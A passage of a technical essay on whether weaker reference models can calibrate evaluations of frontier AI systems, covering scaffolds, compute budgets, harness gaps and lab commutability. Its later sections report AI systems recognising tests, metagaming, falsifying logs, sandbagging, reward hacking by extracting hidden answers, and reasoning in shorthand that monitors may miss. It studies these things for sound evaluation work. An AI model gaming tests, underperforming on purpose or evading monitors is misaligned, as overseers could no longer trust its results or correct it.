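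Five tasks are too few to locate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. Near 50%, a success rate from five independent tasks has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Repeating the same five tasks would not remove the uncertainty about how the system would do on others of that length. The estimate therefore depends heavily on shorter tasks and on the shape of the curve fitted to them.

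If two evaluators both report "at least 16 hours" for a system, nobody can calculate the difference between their results, so the system adds nothing to a panel. When a blood sample exceeds the measuring range, a laboratory can dilute it, measure it again and multiply the result by the dilution factor. METR has to find longer tasks instead, and then work out how the new scale relates to the old one.

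Measurements of weak systems alone cannot establish that relation. If METR's old and new versions agree on a system with a horizon of one hour, an evaluator might assume that they agree everywhere and expect a system at 16 hours on the old version to be at 16 hours on the new one. With Costa's estimated slope of 1.206, it would be at about 28 hours on the new version, and the ends of the slope's 95% interval give 17 and 47 hours.

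Whether a simple adjustment works can depend on the scale. Costa also compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.312 in plain percentages but 0.976 in log-odds, close to the slope of one at which adding a constant would be enough. Six systems are too few to be sure of this, and the interval in log-odds runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa recommends linking versions using systems from different model families whose scores span the range on the old version.

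### When weaker models do predict stronger ones

The strongest argument for calibrating on weaker models is that AI capabilities tend to rise together. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two numbers per model captured most of the pattern in these scores. One tracks general capability, and the other separates models that are relatively better at long documents and coding from those that are relatively better at competition mathematics and web research. When half of each model's scores were hidden, the paper's method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points.

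They also describe earlier results of this kind. Ilić and Gignac found that one factor explained 85% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, and Greg Burnham, who works there, reduced the underlying benchmark scores to general capability plus a remainder tied to the developer. In work on observational scaling laws, Ruan and colleagues derived a few measures of capability from existing models' published scores and used them to predict performance on other tasks.

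Zeng and Papailiopoulos also tested their method on new releases. For each of 27 models, they predicted scores using only older models' data and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one such score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the error, because the supplied scores count as predictions with zero error. The method still succeeded at predicting newer models from older ones. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the method had some of the new model's own scores, as AIPW did, and could use data from recent predecessors. In a separate test on the newest third of the models, predictions were worse when the data came from the oldest third than when they came from the middle third.

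But a method can predict systems' scores very well and still be no help in predicting a small gap between two evaluators. Suppose scores vary between systems with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the method explains 95% of the variance. Its errors still have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which is more than the 3 points that the evaluators in the earlier worked example could tolerate.

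The public scores also mix different scaffolds, graders and prompts. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that changing the testing software can move a score on the same benchmark by more than 5 points. That is about the size of their method's typical error, so differences between evaluators could be hidden in that error. They also excluded near-duplicates, which are the useful data for a commutability study, by keeping only one setting for each model and one version of each benchmark. Including them would have made prediction too easy.

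To justify calibrating on weak models, evaluators would need A's and B's scores on the same tasks for models at many levels, from the reference model up to the frontier. If the gap between the two scores stayed constant or changed in a regular way across those levels, a weak reference model could be good enough for that pair of procedures. In the example with hard tasks, the gap would be zero until the models began to solve hard tasks and would then grow quickly, so it would look constant in data from the weak models alone.

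## Scaffolds, compute budgets and reasoning modes

A reference model as strong as the frontier systems may still respond differently to an evaluation procedure. For example, if two systems are equally good at a task but only one writes private notes, a scaffold that saves those notes between steps helps only that system.

### How one model becomes many systems

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into a test server. The evaluator gives the model tools, such as a command line, and the scaffold manages the model's context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. On a long task, the scaffold can drop the oldest messages (truncation) or have the model replace them with a summary (compaction). It can also keep or delete the private reasoning that many current models write before each action.

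The evaluator also sets a token budget, which ends the run after a set amount of text, and decides how many attempts the model gets and whether to tell it when one fails. Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they write before they act.

The same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, according to *Best Practice*, advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. For example, one host may store the weights at lower precision or accept less text at once.

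### Model effect, procedure effect and interaction

The score of system i under procedure j can be split into parts:

S(i, j) = μ + m(i) + p(j) + q(i, j) + e

- μ is the average score over all systems and procedures.
- m(i) is the model effect, or how much better system i does than the average system.
- p(j) is the procedure effect, or how much procedure j raises every system's score.
- q(i, j) is the interaction, the extra amount that appears only when this system meets this procedure.
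- e is random error.

Subtracting A's score from B's removes μ and m(i), so the gap for system i is [p(B) − p(A)] + [q(i, B) − q(i, A)], plus error. To get d_RM, the evaluator subtracts the panel's average gap from the reference model's. This removes the procedure effects too, leaving only the interactions and error.

If B's scaffold adds 15 points to every system, including the reference model, d_RM is zero and B can align its scores with A's by subtracting 15. If it adds 15 points to frontier systems on average but only 2 to the reference model, d_RM is −13. Differences in how much the scaffold adds to each frontier system produce the term d in the IFCC's error model.

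Some interactions disappear on a different scale. If a system solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves the task at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten attempts raise one system's chance from 5% to 40%, but another's only from 0.1% to 1%. On the scale ln(−ln(1 − p)), both systems gain exactly ln 10 (about 2.3), so an evaluator could correct for the extra attempts.

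The correction fails when a system's chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose one system solves each task half the time, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both score 50% with one attempt. With ten attempts, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. No rescaling of the scores can remove this interaction between system and number of attempts, because the two systems have the same score with one attempt. A reference model that has memorised its solutions resembles the second system, while a frontier system that works by trial and error is closer to the first.

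### One system on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The score measures how efficiently a system plays compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, calls its scaffolds harnesses. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction.

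ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's flagship model on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The games came from a set that ARC Prize does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
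| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points.

Reasoning effort changes Astra's Standard score by up to 45 points and its Provider Adapter score by about 3. An evaluator who used only the Provider Adapter would conclude that effort hardly matters for Astra, although the ceiling at 100% may hide some of its effect. Retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two scores, since the gap is 61.5 points when reasoning effort is set to none.

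The harness also affects whether a run would reach a spending limit. At maximum effort, the Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $17,000. A $20,000 limit would have cut off only the Standard run, which had the lower score.

Astra's results show that the two harnesses are not interchangeable for all frontier systems, but not whether other systems have the same gap. The 35.9 points are the sum of the procedure effect and Astra's own interaction, and data from one system cannot separate the two. One system is also too few to calculate a standard deviation, so the results cannot support a commutability verdict. Counting the six effort levels as six systems would not help much, since they all share the same weights.

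### A second system, and a weak one

The closest thing to a second system is OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction.

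OpenAI ran this comparison itself and stood to benefit from the higher number. But ARC Prize later ran its own tests of Astra and found a large gap in the same direction, which makes the explanation more credible.

At maximum effort, Sol's gap is 25.0 points and Astra's is 35.9. Correcting Sol's official score with Astra's gap would give a prediction of 49.2%, about 11 points too high. Making the correction in log-odds would give a worse prediction, about 87%. These errors suggest an interaction but don't isolate it, because the two systems played different games and different organisations ran the tests.

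Comparing scores from different harnesses has already caused confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. On the Standard harness alone, Astra's lead is 55 points rather than 92. ARC Prize now plans to report both harnesses with clear labels, but the table in its *Results* has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and no column for the harness. It therefore lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% without showing that the scores come from different harnesses.

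The settings might also change which model looks best, although the evidence is weak. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's model, far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's official result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol takes the lead with OpenAI's settings, scoring 38.3%. But that score comes from the public games, on which Sol did better even with the official harness, and Opus 5 was not run with the same changes. A fair comparison would run both models on the same games with both harnesses.

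An evaluator using a weak reference model would have seen none of this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on the official harness. Under the new settings, a reference model at that level would reach 1.6% if it gained as much as Sol did in log-odds, and would stay at 0.4% if it did not respond at all. An evaluator could easily mistake one result for the other, since they differ by only 1.2 points. Either way, the reference model's gap would be at least 34 points smaller than Astra's, and an evaluator who relied on it would think the two harnesses nearly equivalent.

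### Several models under several budgets

A controlled experiment has to run the same models under each procedure. The UK AI Security Institute did this with compute budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, using the same simple scaffold. They raised the token budgets well above the usual levels, used compaction and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. Each model had ten runs at each task, and in half of them it received feedback on whether its submissions were correct.

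The table gives the average gains in points from three changes: a budget above the usual maximum, repeated submissions instead of one, and ten short runs instead of one long run with the same total budget. The gains overlap, so they cannot be added.

| Benchmark | Larger budget | Repeated submissions | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
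| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

Nearly doubling the usual maximum token budget made almost no difference to any model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, so two evaluators who differed only in that budget could use practically any model to compare their scores. But repeated submissions change scores on the same benchmark a lot, and extra runs change HealthBench scores even more. Agreement between scores under two token budgets is therefore no evidence that scores will agree under two different rules on attempts.

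On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues report a gain of 11.9 ± 10.4 points from the larger budget. If 10.4 is the standard deviation between models, as it appears to be, the average gain across the six-model panel has a standard error of 4.2 points. Even a perfectly measured reference model would then have an expanded uncertainty of about 8.5 points, so it could not pass against a limit of 3 points.

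The gains also depend on a model's generation. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models mostly stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones. Newer models tended to benefit less from ten short runs on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A reference model built on an older model could therefore understate the value of a larger budget and overstate the value of extra attempts. These trends are tentative because they come from six models and, on FrontierMath, only 12 tasks.

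Feedback also affects scores on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they were not. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

The effect of a scoring rule can also depend on how a model revises its answers. McFadyen and colleagues credited the best submission in each run. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, results fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept their correct answers and the rule made no difference. A reference model that repeats its first answer would get the same score under each of these rules, even if frontier systems'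 scores changed.

In cyber security, even large token budgets may be too small to show a model's full capability. All ten models that the institute tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites another of the institute's tests, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the highest budget, so OpenAI recommends describing such results as lower bounds.

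### Several models under several scaffolds

McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold, so their results provide little evidence about how models respond to a different one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares specialised scaffolds with a general one on three benchmarks. One specialised scaffold, for example, has prompts written for reproducing scientific results, while the general scaffold works across several kinds of task. According to OpenAI, switching to Anthropic's Claude Code harness on CORE-Bench, one of those benchmarks, changed both measured performance and cost.

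*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reanalyses data from this leaderboard, which cover 29,923 runs by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. Most combinations are missing because such tests are expensive. The models and scaffolds overlap enough to partly separate their effects, but the interaction is harder to estimate. Suppose model 1 has run on scaffolds A and B, and model 2 on B and C. An analyst can add the two differences to compare A with C, but only by assuming that neither difference depends on the model. A commutability study has to test that assumption, so it needs the same models on both scaffolds.

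Running every system on the same scaffold does not remove interactions either. The International Network recommends always grading outputs in the same way, but its advice on prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Identical settings make sense for testing how a prompt works across models, but are less suitable for finding out what each model can do, because results from a prompt that suits a model poorly are weak evidence of its ability. OpenAI similarly distinguishes controlled comparisons from strong elicitation.

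With strong elicitation, the written procedure may be a rule such as "spend 20 hours improving the scaffold, then test on new tasks". The evaluator should apply that rule to the reference model too. Reusing the scaffold from the last frontier system would test a different procedure, and so would spending one afternoon on the reference model and a month on the frontier system.

### Budgets and answers that run out

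Many reference models answer almost immediately, while frontier systems may first write thousands of words of reasoning. Limits on that reasoning can change a frontier system's score without affecting the reference model's. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* set reasoning to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per model call. A reference model that needs 300 tokens would fit within either limit, so its results could not show how many tasks a frontier system fails because 4,096 tokens are too few.

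The overall token budget can go untested for a similar reason. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On three of the five benchmarks, this rule ended at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs, and few ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench without feedback, about a third of all runs used up the token budget. A reference model that soon starts repeating its answers would never reach that limit.

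Evaluators must also decide how to handle unfinished answers. They can mark them wrong, give partial credit or run the task again. McFadyen and colleagues reran every task in which a single response took longer than 90 minutes. If 10% of a frontier system's runs hit such a limit and half of those would succeed on a second try, rerunning them instead of marking them wrong raises the system's score by 5 percentage points. A reference model that always finishes within the limit gets the same score under either rule.

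### When the reasoning is part of the evidence

Some evaluators read a model's reasoning for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance. Suppose evaluator A judges only answers, while evaluator B also reads the reasoning. They flag the same runs of a reference model that writes no reasoning, because both see only its answers. If, in 20% of a frontier system's runs, the reasoning reveals a problem that the answer doesn't, B's flag rate is 20 points higher than A's, and d_RM is −20.

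AuditBench's main models are built on a Llama model that does not reason at length before answering, so success in auditing them is not evidence that an evaluator can interpret a frontier system's reasoning.

The additional text can matter a great deal. OpenAI's playbook describes Apollo Research's test of whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose. The answers gave little sign of this, but in 52% of samples the reasoning showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the control samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had less reason for doubt.

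Access to a model's reasoning varies between evaluators and between models. Anyone who runs an open-weight reference model can read everything it writes, while the developer of a frontier system may hide the reasoning or provide only a summary. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. Suppose B's method catches 90% of bad runs on an open reference model because the model writes its plan in one sentence. If a frontier system does the same but the summary omits that sentence two times out of three, the same method would catch only 30%.

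Full access may not be enough if the text differs from the reference model's. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a series of moves. These were visible notes about a game, and a reader who knew the game could work them out. But a person who had practised only on a reference model's plain English, or an automated monitor tuned on it, might miss a harmful plan written in such shorthand. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also reported that the model's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning harder to use for detecting misbehaviour.

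A reference model can also make reading a model's reasoning look more effective than it is. If the reference model is trained on examples in which a model writes down a hidden goal before acting on it, evaluator B will do very well by reading the reasoning. But a frontier system may act on a similar goal without writing it down, and B would then lose its advantage over A.

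## Systems that recognise a test or exploit its scoring

Unlike a blood sample in an analyser, an AI system may work out that it is being tested and behave differently, or it may look for a way to score well without doing the task. Social scientists call changes in behaviour that come from being observed "reactivity", and it is the main difference between testing AI systems and testing blood.

A reference model that neither recognises tests nor exploits their scoring can be misleading. Two evaluators may agree perfectly on it even though one evaluator's tests are far more artificial or far easier to cheat on. They may then disagree about a frontier system that notices the artificiality or exploits the weakness.

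### Recognition as a system-specific effect

Suppose evaluators A and B measure how often a system deceives users in staged scenarios. A's scenarios are crude and B's are realistic. Let m be the system's rate of deception when it takes a scenario for real use, and m′ its rate when it recognises a test. If r_A and r_B are the shares of each evaluator's scenarios that it recognises, A measures m − r_A(m − m′) and B measures m − r_B(m − m′). The gap between them is

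B − A = (r_A − r_B)(m − m′)

The evaluators therefore disagree only if the system recognises one set of scenarios as tests more often than the other and behaves differently when it recognises a test.

| System | Recognises A's scenarios | Recognises B's scenarios | Deceives if it suspects nothing (m) | Deceives if it recognises a test (m′) | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
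| Reference model | 0% | 0% | 40% | n/a | 40% | 40% |
| Frontier system 1 | 80% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 16% | 34% |
| Frontier system 2 | 80% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Frontier system 3 | 80% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 16% | 16% |

The reference model represents frontier system 2 well, although that system recognises most of A's scenarios as tests. The reference model does not represent system 1. For system 3, the evaluators agree, but both results are 24 points too low, an error that a commutability test cannot reveal.

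In the IFCC's error model, the 18-point gap for system 1 belongs to d, the part of a gap that is specific to one sample. If A ran 1,000 trials on system 1, the standard error would fall to about 1.2 points, but the result would still be close to 16%, because every trial would contain the same clues. New scenarios would help more than repeats, provided they don't share the feature that revealed the old ones as tests.

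Repeated runs of a task often give the same result, even when recognition of the test plays no part. METR runs each task six times. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluation transcripts from real use. It collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked the models questions such as whether someone needed the output or was only going to score it. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude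 Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which *EvalDetectBench* builds on, reported up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

These figures show what models can do when asked. A model that answers correctly may never consider the question unprompted, and a model could hide its ability by answering wrongly.

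A model can also suspect a test without being able to tell tests from real use. Six models gave real coding conversations an average score of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (real use) to 1 (evaluation). Three of the newest models gave a subset of the benchmarks an average above 0.83, which looks less impressive by comparison, although the two results come from different sets of questions.

Measuring test recognition has its own commutability problems. Questions that brought out one model's ability worked less well on others, and a fixed set of questions understated recognition by up to 0.08, a large error when the best and worst of the 12 models are only 0.13 apart. Every judge rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, so how realistic a test seems depends partly on which model is taking it.

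### Recognition and model size

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) argue that test recognition grows predictably with model size. If so, makers could at least predict how a small reference model would fall short. The team trained probes on the activations of 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes' accuracy rose with model size along a power law. However, the team left the Qwen models out of the main analysis, citing anomalous results and possible contamination, and the Qwen results in the appendix do not follow the trend.

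*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same test data on more model sizes within each family. In Qwen 2.5, the best probe's AUROC rose from 0.71 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.79 at 3 billion, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the test data.

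Manek also asked the models directly, and the answers often didn't match the probes, so a probe can find information in a model that the model does not use. The smallest Llama had the highest probe result, 0.87, but its answers were right only 51% of the time, and only 60% of them were usable.

Size is therefore a poor guide to how a particular reference model will behave. The models in both studies are also small by frontier standards, so the results cannot establish whether the power law continues at frontier scale.

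AuditBench's main models may already have some ability to recognise a test. They are built on Llama 3.3 70B, and *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B represents test and deployment prompts differently. This finding does not establish whether the distinction affects how the fine-tuned models behave in an audit.

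### What developers and outside evaluators have seen

Evaluators of frontier systems mostly measure test recognition by counting how often a system remarks in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite several such counts. Apollo Research found these remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a rise from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because such remarks were too frequent for the results to be reliable.

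The best-documented increase in how often a model says it is being tested comes from OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research and OpenAI first reported it in September 2025, and *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces it to part of o3's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. This part was aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. During it, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. On capability tests the share stayed at zero.

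Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term metagaming for a broader kind of reasoning, about how someone might grade or monitor the model. Metagaming became more common on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, since metagaming also became more common in a scenario where the reasoning's length hardly changed.

Metagaming seems to be much rarer in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These counts miss any metagaming that a model does not write down. Li and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that models without a reasoning step mention tests less than 1% of the time, though there is no clear sign that they behave as if unaware of being tested.

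### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best evidence that recognising a test affects models' behaviour comes from experiments that change this recognition. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's work, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that models took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and fewer when researchers added it. Li and colleagues also review several studies that changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by steering activations linked to recognition.

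Correlations are weaker evidence. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a correlation between GPT-5's recognition of tests and non-deceptive behaviour, but Apollo no longer considers it clear evidence that one caused the other. For example, scenarios that offer little incentive to deceive might also look more artificial, so recognition and non-deceptive behaviour would occur together without either causing the other.

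Recognition can also rise without any improvement in behaviour. o3's mentions of alignment tests increased tenfold, but its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of the scenarios. In one scenario, the model answers a survey privately and must then give a safety board a copy of its answers. It reasoned more about hidden checks as the run went on, but falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start.

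Two other scenarios moved in opposite directions between the end of that run and the released model:

| Scenario | Metagaming, end of run | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, end of run | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a quiz when high scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

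Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still trying to tell whether the released model in the log scenario learned to act well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

A system can also guess wrongly what a test rewards. In an alignment test where the right response is to refuse a dangerous instruction, a system may recognise the test and conclude that it should obey. Or it may behave badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In these cases m′ is larger than m and the gap between evaluators changes sign, so no fixed correction for recognition will work on every system.

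### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

Exploiting the scoring has an even larger measured effect. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

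Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts. In November 2025, METR made a similar comparison for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Treatment of cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 2.75 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard the attempt | Not reported | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | About 3.8 hours | Over 270 hours |

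Counting cheats as successes multiplied the earlier model's horizon by 1.4 and Sol's by at least 24. METR's suite is unreliable above 16 hours, so the exact multiple for Sol means little, and METR considers none of the three figures robust. But the scoring rule clearly mattered far less for the earlier model, because METR found cheating in only 14 of its 385 runs. METR had already described cheating by o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), and thought the problem was general rather than specific to one model or developer.

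If two evaluators differed only in this rule, a reference model that never cheats would get the same horizon from both. The reference model would therefore be a tolerable stand-in for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but useless as one for Sol. By contrast, when METR tried leaving out seven faulty tasks, the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by about 28%, so an evaluator could plausibly correct for that change with a single factor.

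The difference is large enough to affect a safety judgement. In its 2025 report, METR considered a horizon of 20 hours still too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. Sol's horizon is below 20 hours under the standard rule and far above it if cheats count. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

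Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure understates the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, while scoring it as a success treats skill at finding bugs as skill at the task. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The choice depends on whether the measurand is what a system can do within the task's rules or what it can achieve by any means.

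Evaluators with the same rule can still differ in how much cheating they catch. If evaluator A catches 95% of it and evaluator B catches 60%, a system that passes 4% of the tasks by cheating will score 1.4 points higher with B than with A. If it passes 40% of them that way, the difference is 14 points, and for a reference model that never cheats it is zero. METR's monitor caught 95% of known cases, but those came from other models, so the figure might not hold for a model that cheats in new ways. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so differences in these can also make evaluators' results differ.

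### Training a reference model to recognise tests

Makers could give a reference model the missing reaction, for example by training it to be honest whenever a prompt contains a particular sign of a test and to deceive otherwise. Both m and m′ would then be known. An evaluator whose scenarios contain the sign would report too little deception, and the organiser could calculate the shortfall. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach, instilling contrasting beliefs to measure how far a model seeks reward.

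Planted recognition may be as unrepresentative as any other planted behaviour. It would probably depend on a few signs, whereas frontier systems seem to draw on many. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to classify transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software problems and one of professional tasks. It classified almost none as evaluations when asked about the motive behind the request, but more than 89% when asked where the same transcripts came from. Nobody knows which of these judgements would affect its behaviour in a test.

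The reaction may also differ between models in their internal activations and written reasoning. Manek's probes worked best in the last few layers of Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but in the first few layers of those with 14 and 32 billion. A probe set up on a small reference model could therefore read the wrong layers of a larger one. In o3's reasoning, words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" came to refer to oversight, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. A monitor calibrated only on a reference model that writes "this is a test" would probably miss such words.

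METR has also had to rely on imitations. Its monitor for deliberate underperformance caught 79% of artificial examples. It flagged seven runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, all of them false alarms. This is reassuring if real underperformance resembles the artificial examples, but METR acknowledged that it might not find direct evidence even if the model were underperforming.

Still, commutability requires only that an imitation produce the same gap between procedures, even if it works by a different mechanism. Evaluators can check this by running the reference model and the panel on several versions of a scenario, from crude to realistic. Suppose the panel's average rate of deception rises gradually with realism, from 16% to 25% to 34%. A model that reacts to one planted sign would stay at 10% until the sign disappears and then jump to 40%. It might match the panel's gap between some pair of versions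 by luck, but it would fail to match most of them.

Checkpoints from a frontier system's own training might make better calibration models, because nobody deliberately trained them to react to tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a training run of o3 whose early and late versions differ in how often they mention alignment tests, though they presumably also differ in capability. Only the developer has such checkpoints, so outside evaluators would need its cooperation to use them.

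## What to do when a reference model fails

One remedy is to replace the failed model with one closer to the frontier system. A checkpoint from that system's own training is about as close as a reference model can get. Medical laboratories do something similar when a processed material fails, making a new one from something closer to real samples, such as serum pooled from ordinary donors. They can also keep the imperfect material and correct for its error, or use it for fewer purposes.

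### Serum pools and retained frontier models

People who are short of iron have more of a protein called the soluble transferrin receptor in their blood. Commercial tests for it give very different results, and there is no reference procedure to show which is right. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) and a British institute released a reference material for these tests. It contains receptor that insect cells make from the human gene, in human serum that has no receptor of its own.

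*Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability* (Lyle, Budd and colleagues, 2023) compared this reference material with two sets of three serum pools. Only one set followed a strict published protocol. Laboratories measured the materials and 20 single-donor samples in triplicate, in two runs before recalibration and two after. The team dropped two of the eight procedures, one because several samples fell below its range and the other because its results scattered too much. They then calculated the difference between the highest and lowest median bias among the remaining six.

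| Calibration | Spread between the six procedures |
|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 207.8% |
| WHO material | 55.7% |
| Serum pools, other preparation | 13.8% |
| Serum pools, strict protocol | 4.6% |

All the materials passed the commutability test on all six procedures, so the test did not distinguish the WHO material from pools that seem to work much better. Lyle and colleagues suspect that the WHO material performs worse because of its insect-cell protein, which is 20 amino acids shorter than the natural one and lacks one of its sugars. But the comparison is uneven, because the laboratories diluted the WHO material and recalibrated their instruments with it, while the team recalibrated to the pools only on paper, by fitting a line to each procedure's results on three pools. The team acknowledges that an experiment still has to confirm that the pools work in practice.

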